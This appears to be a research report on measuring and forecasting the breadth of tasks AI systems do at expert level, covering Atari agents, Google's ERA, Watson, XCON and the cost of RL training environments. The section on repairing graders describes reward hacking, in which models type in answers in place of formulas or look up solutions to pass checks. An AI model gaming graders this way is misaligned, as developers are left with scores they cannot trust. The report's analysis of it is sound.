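# Forecasting How Many Tasks Specialised AI Systems Can Do at Expert Level

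## What counts as a narrow AI system, and how is breadth measured?

A narrow, or specialised, AI system is one designed, trained or tuned for a single task or a family of similar tasks. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, is a standard example. A general-purpose model is one that its developer offers for many unrelated tasks. Most such models are large language models, like the ones behind ChatGPT, and the same model can draft a contract and debug a program. Some narrow systems have long outplayed every human at their one task. It is harder to say how many tasks AI can do at that standard, partly because the answer depends heavily on how one counts them.

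The line between narrow and general AI systems has blurred. Developers now train one general model on a broad mass of text, then use post-training to improve it at chosen kinds of work, such as programming. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report, improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training. A model with heavy post-training on software still accepts a broad range of requests, even though its developersQ concentrated on one kind of work. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) had already placed language models in both categories, listing the best of the day as narrow systems for short essays and simple coding, and listing language models again as general systems.

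A task is a piece of work with a stated goal and a way to judge whether someone reached it, such as calculating the premium for an insurance policy. General abilities like being good with numbers don't count. Researchers who want a long list of tasks usually use O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Its *Task Statements* list has 18,838 entries, each belonging to exactly one occupation. An entry is "core" if at least 67% of the workers surveyed find it relevant to their job and its average importance rating is at least 3 out of 5; otherwise it is "supplemental". The entries vary in breadth, and a single one covers writing prose, both fiction and nonfiction.

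A system performs a task at expert level if it does the task at least as well as a person who does it professionally. For example, a system that calculates insurance premiums must produce figures as sound as a working actuary's. It has to do more than outperform a layman, but it doesn't have to outperform the best actuary. Studies set the threshold for expert level at quite different points, so a reported percentage means very little unless the threshold is also given.

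### From a list of tasks to a percentage

Breadth is the share of a stated list of tasks on which AI reaches a stated bar, with each task counting according to its weight:

B = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here n is the number of tasks, the weights w add up to 1, and p is 1 if AI clears the bar on a task and 0 otherwise.

If AI passes six of the ten tasks in a hypothetical job with a 40-hour week, B is 60% when all tasks have equal weight. If those six are quick tasks, such as filing and logging, that together take ten hours, B is 25% when tasks are weighted by working hours. Both figures are correct, but 60% is the share of kinds of work AI can do, while 25% is the share of the week that work takes up. Unlike weighting by hours, equal weighting depends on how finely the tasks are divided. Splitting one passed task into three smaller ones raises B to eight out of twelve, or 67%, although neither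 the AI nor the job has changed.

Real occupations show gaps of this size in both directions. Data on hours are scarce because the O*NET ratings described in *What's New?* (2026) cover a task's importance, relevance and frequency but not how long it takes. In *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimated the missing durations. They used a language model to judge which of two tasks in the same occupation takes longer to do once. They then solved for durations that matched this ranking as far as possible and, when multiplied by the known frequencies, added up to a seven-hour working day.

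Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues applied the resulting time weights to tasks "exposed" to AI, meaning tasks that a language model could speed up considerably, which is a lower bar than expert level. Exposed tasks make up 44% of massage therapists' tasks but only 16% of their time, because treatment plans and record-keeping take much less time than massage. For actuaries, the share rises from 37% of tasks to 89% of time. Of the 25 most exposed occupations, 11 dropped off the list once time replaced the usual weights. The 89% is a rough figure, because the researchers' check against 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations compared the order of the tasks by length and did not measure anyone's hours. The correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.66, about the same as between one worker and the group.

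Measured breadth also depends on the standard of performance. In the invented job, AI might do six tasks acceptably, five as well as the average worker and two as well as the best expert, so its breadth by count would be 60%, 50% or 20%. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on real work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. Experienced workers rated answers from 41 language models to tasks from the workers' own fields, making over 60,000 evaluations on a scale from 1 to 9. Without any editing, 60% of the answers were at least minimally sufficient, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better than an average worker's. Presumably even fewer would match the best expert's.

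Mertens and colleagues kept only tasks on which GPT-4 had estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time, so their numbers exclude purely physical work. The 60% figure is an average success rate over answers, which does not by itself determine breadth. A model that succeeds on 60% of attempts at every task has a breadth of 100% if passing a task means succeeding more often than not, and zero if it means succeeding nine times in ten. The same average could come from a model that always succeeds at 60% of the tasks and always fails at the rest.

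### One system or many

Forecasts often conflate the number of tasks that at least one AI system can do with the number that a single system can do. If ten separate programs each master a different task on a list of ten, AI as a whole has a breadth of 100% and the best single system has a breadth of 10%. The figure for AI as a whole is always at least as high as the figure for the best single system. A prediction that "AI will do 80% of these tasks by 2035" could mean that one system will do 80% of them, or that some system will exist for each of those tasks, which could require funding many separate projects.

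The distinction came up when Grace (2016), a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, asked blog readers for concrete tasks to put before AI researchers. One commenter had suggested describing an arbitrary video and commenting on the lyrics of an unheard song, and added that one system that does both might take longer to arrive than a separate system for each. Language models have made the single-system reading more natural but also harder to apply. A laboratory can release several versions of one model, each with different post-training, or a product that passes each request to whichever specialist program suits it. Whether that counts as one system or several is a matter of convention, which a forecaster has to settle before counting.

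### Feasible tasks

Many forecasts concern what somebody could build, rather than what already exists or what one system can do. The usual definition of a feasible task comes from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a survey of machine learning researchers. A task is feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to. Respondents were told to ignore whether it would choose to. Each respondent saw four tasks drawn at random from a longer list. Some gave the probability that each would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years; others gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Each task had its own performance standard. Folding laundry required matching the median clothing-store employee in quality and speed, and StarCraft 2 required beating the best human players at least half the time.

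There is good reason to set the laboratory's choice aside, because machine learning researchers have no special knowledge of what determines it. Whether a company builds a laundry-folding robot, for example, depends on wages, demand and its managers' tastes. Morris and colleagues similarly argue that a definition of advanced AI should rest on what a system can do, not on whether it is deployed, because legal and social obstacles unrelated to the technology can delay deployment.

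However, forecasts of feasibility are hard to check. A successful demonstration shows that a task is feasible and gives a latest possible date for when it became so. Without one, we usually can't tell whether the task is beyond the best laboratory or whether no laboratory has chosen to spend a year on it. Someone who predicted in 2016 that a certain task would be feasible by 2026 can therefore be proved right but hardly ever proved wrong. The tasks with clear results are mostly those that laboratories found profitable or prestigious, so they are a skewed sample of the list.

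The definition also applies to one task at a time. If a thousand tasks are feasible, a laboratory could do any one of them within a year, but not necessarily all of them within a year, or even within ten. Feasible breadth can therefore be high even if doing all the tasks would be enormously expensive.

Economists who estimate AI's reach across occupations face a similar choice. For *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven language models judge whether AI could at least halve the time needed for each task on the Department of Labor's list, at equal quality. A task scores 1 if a standalone AI system would suffice, 0 if AI would not help enough, and partial credit if the gain depends on further software, integration or visual capabilities. Their index counts fewer exposed workers than the most widely used earlier index, from 2023, when partial credit is set at the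 customary one half, but more when it is set at zero. They conclude that the right amount of credit can't be determined from data. A forecast of feasible tasks in effect sets it to 1 wherever a top laboratory could add what is missing within a year.

### Two formal treatments

"Levels of AGI", a scheme from Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sorts AI systems on a grid. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks.) The rows give performance relative to people, and the two columns separate narrow systems from general ones. Above the lowest levels, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a system's English writing is compared with that of people fluent in English.

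| Level | Bar | Narrow example | General example, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4, Virtuoso | 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

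At Level 3, "expert" means performing as well as the top tenth of skilled people, but most discussions of work use the term to mean matching an ordinary professional, which is closer to Level 2.

A general system reaches a level by meeting that level's bar on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks count or what share "most" requires, though they expected a very high share, probably short of 100%. The grid therefore sets the bar in the formula for breadth, but not the task list or the weights. Later work has tried to fill some of these gaps. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" column between narrow and general for systems that handle a diverse set of tasks across several domains. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities, on the ground that existing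 benchmarks miss much of human cognition.

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, starts from difficulty instead. The idea in Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, is that a general agent is one that handles everything up to some level of difficulty, however modest that level is. Let ψ(h) be the agent's average success on tasks of difficulty h. Three quantities follow:

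Capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h·ψ(h) dh

Generality: Γ = 1/S

Capability is the area under the success curve. Spread measures how far the curve departs from a step function, where the system succeeds at every task below a certain difficulty and fails at every task above it.

An agent that solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond has a capability of 5, an M of 12.5, a spread of √(25 − 25) = 0, and infinite generality. An agent that solves half the tasks at every difficulty from 0 to 10 also has a capability of 5, but its M is 25, its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5, and its generality is 0.2. Both would score 50% on a test with equally many tasks at each difficulty from 0 to 10. Generality does not measure how difficult a task an agent can solve. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), which set out an earlier form of the measure, points out that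 an agent perfect up to difficulty 5 and one perfect up to difficulty 2 both have infinite generality.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested the measure on letter-series puzzles, in which the solver works out missing letters in a sequence, with 48 people and 12 computer programs. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions were highly capable but less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that followed their kind of pattern but failed on simple series that followed a different one. In another test, however, simple reinforcement learning programs, which learn by trial and error, were more general than humans of similar capability.

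The more general an AI system is, the more a forecaster can infer from one result about others. A fully general agent that solves a task also solves every easier one, so a single number describes what it can do. With a specialised agent, the forecaster has to check each task separately. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) makes the same point about benchmarks: two systems with quite different profiles can have the same average score, so that score cannot predict how either will do when the mix of difficulties changes.

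These measures all require a scale of difficulty, and the choice of scale affects the results much as the choice of weights affects measured breadth. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers, changing the definition of difficulty changed which program was the most general. Professional work has no agreed scale. The time a person needs is the obvious candidate, but in Mertens and colleagues' data, a tenfold increase in working time lowered the share of acceptable answers by only about 6.6 percentage points. On that scale the success curve is nearly flat, much like that of the agent that solves half the tasks at every difficulty. Noisy grading may account for some of the flatness. Even so, in text-based office work, knowing that a model can do an eight-hour task is little help in predicting which one-hour tasks it will fail.

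## Have teams extended specialised systems to beat experts at many tasks?

Teams have extended specialised systems to beat experts at many tasks, but mostly within a single family of tasks. The clearest cases are in games and, more recently, scientific computing, where one team applied one design to many tasks. Attempts to move a system from one kind of professional work to another have been much less successful.

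### Atari games

The longest record comes from games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. In 2015 the AI laboratory DeepMind published DQN (short for Deep Q-Network), a program that learned 49 of these games from the screen image and the score. DeepMind wrote the program once, fixed one group of settings, and trained a fresh copy on each game. Researchers report results on a scale that Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* sets out:

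normalised score = 100 × (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

The human baseline is a professional games tester who had about two hours of practice on each game, so a score of 100% is well short of the best human play. DQN reached at least 75% on 29 of the 49 games. Its performance fell sharply without experience replay, which stores past moments of play and trains the system on random samples of them.

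By 2019, DeepMind's best agents beat the tester on 51 or 52 of the 57 games in the standard set. They often learned nothing on the others, which their average scores did not show. DeepMind's MuZero, for example, had a mean score of 5,662% but did no better than random play on *Venture*.

In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) built an agent that beat the human tester on all 57 Atari games. They started from an earlier agent, Never Give Up, which beat the tester on 51 games, and worked on the games it failed. The failures fell into groups, each with its own cause.

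In *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall!* and *Private Eye*, a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first point. Never Give Up had already addressed this by giving the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, but the bonus lowered scores in other games. In *Surround*, trapping the opponent earns a point and restarts the round, while wandering keeps producing new situations, so the agent scored no better than chance. When the team used separate neural networks for the points and the bonus, the score rose almost to the maximum. Scores in *Solaris* improved most when they doubled the stretch of play over which the network traces an action's consequences, from 80 steps to 160.

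*Skiing* was the hardest game. The player loses five seconds for each missed gate but learns the total only at the bottom of the hill. Agents of this kind discount later rewards, counting a reward n steps away at γⁿ of its value. A reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 of its value when γ = 0.99, so the agent in effect ignores it, but for 0.90 when γ = 0.9999. An earlier agent beat the tester on *Skiing* with the higher γ, but that setting made learning unstable on other games. The team therefore added a controller that chooses among 32 combinations of discount and novelty bonus, favouring whichever is earning the most points in the current game.

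Agent57 beat the tester on all 57 games. It passed 51 of them within 5 billion frames, or about 2.6 years of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second. The last game, *Skiing*, took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years. *Skiing* was hard partly because the tester was so good at it that a perfect run scores only 108%.

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) then introduced MEME, an agent that reaches human level with about a two-hundredth of the experience Agent57 needed. After 200 million frames, MEME scored about 862,000 on *Asterix*, more than the 763,000 Agent57 reached after 90 billion. It did not match Agent57 on every game, however, scoring 41,000 on *Alien* to Agent57's 253,000.

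DeepMind needed about five years to get from roughly half of the games to all of them, and the last handful took much of that time. People extended the system by working out why it did poorly on a group of games and adding a general-purpose fix. The result was one training method and 57 separately trained agents, so the agent that mastered *Skiing* can't play *Pong*. In the previous section's terms, AI as a whole still has a breadth of 100% on this list.

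### Board games and a single group of settings

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat a top Go professional in 2016, had learned partly from records of human games. A year later, AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, without records of human games. It beat the strongest existing program in each game, and those programs were already better than any person. Engineers still supplied the rules of each game and a way of encoding its board and moves.

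AlphaZero chooses a move by searching ahead, which requires knowing exactly what each move leads to. Atari games don't give the player that information. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which keeps AlphaZero's search but replaces the rules with a learned model. The model turns the screen or board into an internal summary, then predicts, for each imagined step, which moves look promising and how well they will turn out. MuZero stayed superhuman at the three board games and beat the human tester on 51 of 57 Atari games, for a total of 54 tasks out of 60. This one design change extended AlphaZero's approach to a new domain in about two years. Other agents could already play most of those Atari games, so although MuZero could do many more tasks than AlphaZero, it added few to the total that AI systems could do.

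*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) presents Dreamer, a system designed to avoid the expert retuning that learning algorithms usually need when they move between domains, such as from video games to robots. Dreamer handles over 150 tasks in eight domains with the same settings. It has three networks. One predicts what will happen, another estimates how good that would be, and the third picks actions by practising inside the predictions.

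What the team added by hand was mainly protection against differences of scale. A reward may be 1 in one task and 10,000 in another, and a network tuned for the first can break down on the second. One remedy compresses large numbers:

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

This turns 1 into 0.69 and 10,000 into 9.21. The 2023 preprint *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* tested such techniques by removing them one at a time on 14 tasks. Each technique was critical for some tasks and made little difference to others. This pattern is much like Agent57's, except that the techniques now covered robots and mazes as well as Atari.

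Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer on 150 tasks, but they compared it with other algorithms, many of them tuned for a particular benchmark, and not with human experts. Dreamer usually won, though it only tied with the best specialised method on one set of 16 games. In their best-known result, Dreamer learned to find diamonds in *Minecraft* without human examples. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes to find one. Every Dreamer agent did so within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play, in a version of the game that makes breaking blocks easier. An earlier system needed recordings of human players and 720 graphics processors for nine days, while Dreamer needed one processor for the same time. The team still trains a separate agent for each task and leaves a single model for all domains to future work.

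### Scientific software

Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) comes closer to professional work. It writes programs for scientific problems with a numerical measure of success, such as forecast error. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues described it in a 2025 preprint, *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, and *Nature* published the work in May 2026.

ERA gives a general-purpose language model the problem, the data and the scoring rule. The model writes a program, ERA runs and scores it, and the model then rewrites one of the programs produced so far. To pick which one, ERA computes a priority for each:

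priority = r + c · (1/n) · √N / (1 + v)

In this formula, r is the program's rank by score, from 0 to 1, n is the number of programs so far, v is the number of attempts made on this program and its descendants, N is the sum of v over all programs, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The first term favours good programs and the second favours those with fewer attempts, so the search can go back to an old idea when a promising one stalls. The team tuned this design on 16 practice competitions from Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, and then applied it in six fields.

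| Field | Expert work used as the bar | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Genomics: merging cell data from different laboratories | Published methods on a public leaderboard | 40 of 87 programs beat every published method, the best by 14% |
| COVID-19 hospital admissions | The combined forecast of dozens of expert teams | Average error of 26 against 29 for the 2024–25 season, in retrospect |
| General time series | A public leaderboard as of May 2025 | First place with a separate program for each dataset; competitive with one program for all |
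| Satellite images | Recent academic papers | Better than the published results |
| Activity in a zebrafish brain | The benchmark's own models | Ahead of all of them, after a separate search for the shortest forecasts |
| Difficult integrals | A standard numerical routine | 17 of 19 test integrals within 3%; the routine had failed on all of them |

This bar is the best published work, which is a higher standard than the work of an ordinary professional. But Aygün and colleagues compared programs with other programs, and did not give a group of scientists the same problem and computing power and a deadline.

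The genomics result is solid, because the team developed the programs on one dataset and tested them on six others. The COVID-19 result in the table is weaker, partly because ERA used the figures as of May 2025, including any later corrections, which the original forecasters did not have. On three weeks the team held back for a further comparison, ERA's main model had an error of 14.4, worse than the 12.9 of the experts' combined forecast. Fourteen other ERA programs beat the experts on those weeks, the best with an error of 11.6, but they were the best of several dozen.

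Live forecasts are better evidence, since nobody can fit them to results that don't exist yet. Google Research began sending weekly forecasts to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in November 2025, and by April they ranked at or near the top of the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19 (Google Research, 2026). Dorfman and Brenner (2026), in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, report the best season average of any team for both diseases and for RSV, another respiratory virus. The biostatistician who runs the flu and COVID-19 leaderboards is also a consultant to Google's project, but the scoring rule is public, which leaves little room for favouritism.

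People added much less per task here than in the Atari work. For genomics, they chose a dataset and gave ERA machine-written summaries of published methods. A single search took about seven hours. Even without the summaries, ERA beat the leaderboard. Its best program combined two known methods, one that removes differences between laboratories across the whole dataset and one that removes them among neighbouring cells.

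Small hints could still matter a lot. In the time-series work, the all-purpose program's error fell from 0.82 to 0.77 after the team allowed it more configurations and advised it to use a library of public holidays. Further searching reduced the error to 0.734. For the integrals, people had to check each problem by hand, which limited how many they could use.

By May 2026 Google's researchers and their collaborators had written eight papers applying ERA to particular problems, including mapping carbon dioxide from a weather satellite and forecasting retail sales. A large part of this breadth comes from the language model that ERA uses. When Aygün and colleagues had GPT-5 try the genomics problem 1,000 times without ERA's search, its best attempt was about as good as what the search found with the same model. But on a flu-forecasting problem, the search improved the results of all five models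 they tried, and it cut the error of Google's newer Gemini 3.1 Pro from 92 to 73. ERA is best thought of as a specialised layer on a general-purpose model, and the layer may matter less on a given problem as models improve.

Google DeepMind's hurricane model has clearly beaten expert forecasters, but only on tropical storms. AFP (2026) reports in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Michael Lowry (2026), a hurricane specialist, found in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that it had predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts that season, by up to 30% at five days. It predicted storms' strength about as well as those forecasts did.

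### Systems that did not travel well

In expert systems, which dominated commercial AI in the 1980s, people supplied all the knowledge by hand. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built one called R1, later renamed XCON, for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. It used if-then rules to take a customer's order for a computer, add missing parts and work out how everything fitted together. Digital began using it regularly in 1980, when it had fewer than 1,000 rules. The company then extended it to other computers in its range and built related programs, including one to help sales staff.

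XCON worked well and saved Digital a great deal of money, but it was hard to keep up to date. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported that after seven years it had 6,200 rules, that about half of them changed every year, and that changing them was getting harder. That is about 60 rules a week. New products made old rules wrong, and a new rule could break others that had worked. Someone had to find and rewrite every affected rule, whereas an Atari agent can train again when its game changes.

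IBM's effort to extend Watson to other tasks failed in a different way. A core team of about 20 researchers had spent some four years building Watson for the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and in 2011 it beat two of the show's greatest champions. The researchers had tens of thousands of old clues with known answers, so they could test every change against questions like those Watson would face.

IBM then took Watson into cancer care, where nothing comparable existed. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson-based adviser and shelved it before it was ready for patients, according to university auditors. For a second product, doctors at a New York cancer hospital trained Watson largely on invented patients, a few hundred at most for each type of cancer. The health news site STAT reported in 2018 that IBM's internal documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations.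 Most published tests of this product measured how often it agreed with a hospital's doctors, so even a perfect score would not show that it was better than them at anything. IBM sold much of its health business in 2022.

The US Food and Drug Administration's list of AI-enabled medical devices passed 1,200 entries in 2025, and about three-quarters of them were for radiology. But a typical radiology product looks for only one finding or a few on one kind of scan, such as bleeding on a head scan or nodules in the lung. Some are very good. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with over 100,000 women, two radiologists read every mammogram in one group. In the other group, AI helped read the mammograms and sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no more false alarms.

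But a radiologist still read every scan in the trial, so it tested a person and a program working together, and on only one disease. There are hundreds of such products, but each succeeds at a narrow task, several often detect the same finding, and nobody has combined them into a system that can read any scan. Coverage grows one task at a time because each task needs its own labelled images, trial and approval.

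### What separates the successes from the failures

The successful cases tend to meet four conditions. Tasks share an interface, so new ones arrive in a format the system already handles. Practice takes few resources, scoring is automatic, and the data match real use.

| Case | Shared interface | Cheap practice | Automatic score | Data match real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari and board games | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
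| ERA | Yes, program code | Yes | Yes, once someone designs it | Mostly |
| Hurricane model | Within one domain | No, only past storms | Yes | Yes |
| Watson on *Jeopardy!* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Watson in cancer care | No | No | No | No |
| XCON | Within one company's products | No | Partly | Until the products changed |
| Radiology products | Partly, by type of scan | No | Partly, often after a delay | Varies by hospital |

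Easily repeated practice helps AI systems reach expert level but isn't essential. Nobody can rerun the Atlantic hurricane season, but decades of records were enough to train expert-level forecasting systems. A shared interface does little on its own to broaden what a system can do. Radiologists already work with digital images in a standard file format, yet AI products for radiology have stayed narrow.

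An automatic score looks more important. Every system here that added many tasks quickly had one, and so do contest programming and Olympiad mathematics, where AI has also reached the top human level. The score also has to measure the right thing. In one follow-up project, Google's researchers asked ERA to explain the activity of a simulated zebrafish brain. Although ERA had an interface, practice and a score, it first found programs that predicted the activity well through statistical shortcuts. It recovered the mechanism that produced the activity only after the researchers supplied the brain's wiring diagram, information that the score didn't capture.

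Watson's success and its later failure involved the same company and related technology, but all four conditions changed at once, so we can't tell from this case which of them mattered most. We can't tell from the whole table either, because it has only seven rows.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers should stop aiming for breadth in a single system because, with limited resources, a system that concentrates on one task will beat one that covers many. Their main example is AlphaFold, and they doubt that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry would match a specialist at either. They offer no new data, and existing results only partly support them. The trained players in Atari and *Minecraft* were specialists, and ERA did better on time series with a separate program for each dataset.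 But the methods used to produce these specialists became steadily more general, and Dreamer, using a single group of settings, beat many algorithms that experts had tuned for one benchmark. Their position allows for such general methods, since they would judge an AI by how fast it learns new tasks.

There is also a selection effect, because Aygün and colleagues picked problems that had a score and DeepMind picked games, which come with one. Their results are good evidence that a well-equipped team can now quickly add tasks that have a score, but little evidence of how much professional work has one. For the rest, someone has to invent a score, and Aygün and colleagues write that in open-ended science this takes considerable expertise and repeated revision.

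## How does engineering effort add tasks to an AI system, and what does it cost?

People can quickly extend an AI system to tasks that can be scored automatically, so AI companies now spend heavily on ways to score ordinary professional work. They place a general-purpose model in a reinforcement learning (RL) environment, which is a simulated workplace, program or website. The model attempts tasks there, a grader (a test, a program or another model) scores each attempt, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) attribute recent improvements in how models handle Excel and PowerPoint directly to this kind of training. They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the AI industry.

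Much of this trade is confidential. The best account comes from Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people at AI laboratories and environment start-ups for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026. Their sources are anonymous and some sell environments, but buyers and sellers gave similar prices.

### Teaching a model to use spreadsheets

A laboratory starts by choosing a kind of work, usually one that is valuable and easy to score. Mathematics and programming came first, and demand is now growing fast for office work such as filing expense reports. Spreadsheets are an obvious choice because many professions use them and a program can compare a finished workbook with a correct one.

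The laboratory then builds or buys an environment where the model can practise, either an imitation of Excel or Excel itself. The environment determines which actions the model can take, such as reading cells or writing formulas, and what each action does. One spreadsheet environment can support hundreds of tasks. *Spreadsheet-RL* (Chi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used the real Excel and gave every attempt its own folder, so that many attempts could run at once without overwriting each other's files. It also gave the model special tools for common operations, such as finding a heading or deleting a row.

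The next step is to write the tasks and graders. A task might ask for a pivot table of revenue by region, with a grader that compares the result with a reference solution. Software engineers usually build the environment, while contractors who know the field write the instructions, the expected solution and the scoring rule. Slides are harder to grade because there is no single correct deck. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, vendors hire management consultants and designers to write a rubric, a list of qualities to score.

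Chi and colleagues built training tasks without experts. They collected 18,855 discussion threads from an Excel help forum, where people had posted a workbook and a problem. AI coding agents used the replies to build a correct version of each workbook, and automatic checks removed the failures, leaving 5,928 tasks. The model attempted each task several times. Each attempt scored 1 if all the relevant cells matched the correct version and 0 otherwise, and training reinforced the successful attempts.

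The team tested the model on SpreadsheetBench, a set of 912 tasks that also come from online forums. At first the model solved 12.0%. Instructions tailored to spreadsheets raised this to 15.6%, the full set of tools to 19.3%, and RL to 23.4%. Nearly two-thirds of the gain came from the instructions and tools that engineers added before RL. The result is far from the state of the art because the model is very small. Microsoft reported 57.7% for its Copilot agent in 2025.

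Gains on professional tasks were uneven. Success rose from 15.6% to 29.3% in beginner's finance and from 0.5% to 3.2% in human resources, but stayed at 1.1% in real estate. "Spreadsheets" is therefore too broad a label for what the model learned. To get good real-estate workbooks, a laboratory would probably have to add real-estate tasks or use a much stronger model.

### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

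A model learns from a task only if some attempts do better than others. In its simplest form, the training method that Chi and colleagues used gives each attempt a credit:

credit = score − average score of all attempts at the same task

Suppose a model attempts the pivot-table task 64 times and succeeds 16 times. The average score is 0.25, so each success gets a credit of +0.75 and each failure −0.25, and training shifts the model towards what it did in the successes. If all 64 attempts succeed or all 64 fail, every score equals the average, so every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the attempts the laboratory paid for.

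*Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (Zhang, 2026) gives the strength of the learning signal as p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. The signal peaks at 0.25 when half the attempts succeed. It is about 0.02 at a pass rate of 2% and 0.21 at 70%.

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. The signal is weak at that level, but a batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of containing at least one success if the pass rate is 2%, compared with 6% if it is 0.1%. The minimum also screens out broken tasks, since a task that no attempt passes may be impossible. A person solving the task without seeing the answer is one way to rule that out.

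Builders may drop a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. The task is still useful at that point, because the signal is 84% of its maximum. But its pass rate will presumably keep rising, and the computing time is better spent on a harder task.

A pass rate depends on the model as well as the task, so laboratories like to have tasks of varying difficulty, including some that the model can't yet do but may be able to learn from later in training. As models improve, tasks become too easy to be useful. A copied website stays useful for longer, because the laboratory can reuse it with new tasks and new models. Adding a kind of work therefore involves both one-off and recurring expenses.

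### Repairing the grader

Models often find ways to score well without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if the grader checks only whether a spreadsheet cell shows the right total, the model can type in the number instead of writing a formula, and the workbook will be wrong as soon as somebody changes the data. A better grader also checks the formula, as Chi and colleagues' grader does for some tasks. In programming tasks, models have looked up the solution in later versions of the same code.

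Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently called resistance to reward hacking the most important quality of an environment. Achieving it takes many rounds of testing and repair. Replacing the grading program with an AI judge can create new problems. In one case Zhang describes, a learned grader's scores for software fixes depended more on the style of the model's reasoning than on whether the fix was correct. An environment can also mark an attempt as failed when the model did nothing wrong, for instance because a simulated customer misbehaved, and some teams now exclude such attempts from training.

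This checking makes quality control the main obstacle to growth. According to one founder, finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work are hard. Contractors may secretly use a language model to write their tasks. One laboratory researcher complained that many website copies are too buggy to be useful.

### What tasks and environments cost

Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, according to Barber and Denain. A few complex software tasks cost $20,000. Kourabi and Patel report that a simple copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Exclusive rights make an environment or task four to five times as expensive.

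An environment's cost per task depends heavily on how many tasks share it. If 200 tasks share one, a $20,000 copy of a website adds $100 to the cost of each task, while a $300,000 copy of a product adds $1,500, which may be more than the task itself costs.

The laboratory must also pay for the attempts. The usual estimate comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They run Mechanize, a company that sells RL environments. They count tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes:

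500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480 per training run

$480 × 5 runs = $2,400 per task

The $2,400 total assumes 500,000 tokens, a projection for mid-2026. With the 100,000 that Erdil and colleagues considered typical in August 2025, the total is $480. The $15 was the retail price of Grok 4, a leading model of the time, and supplying the tokens may cost far less. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At that margin, supplying computing that retails for $2,400 would cost about $360.

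Erdil and colleagues use the retail price because a company can't sell the output of chips it is using for training. This is reasonable when customers want more than the company can supply, as Anthropic says its customers have. For a company with idle chips, the lower figure is more accurate.

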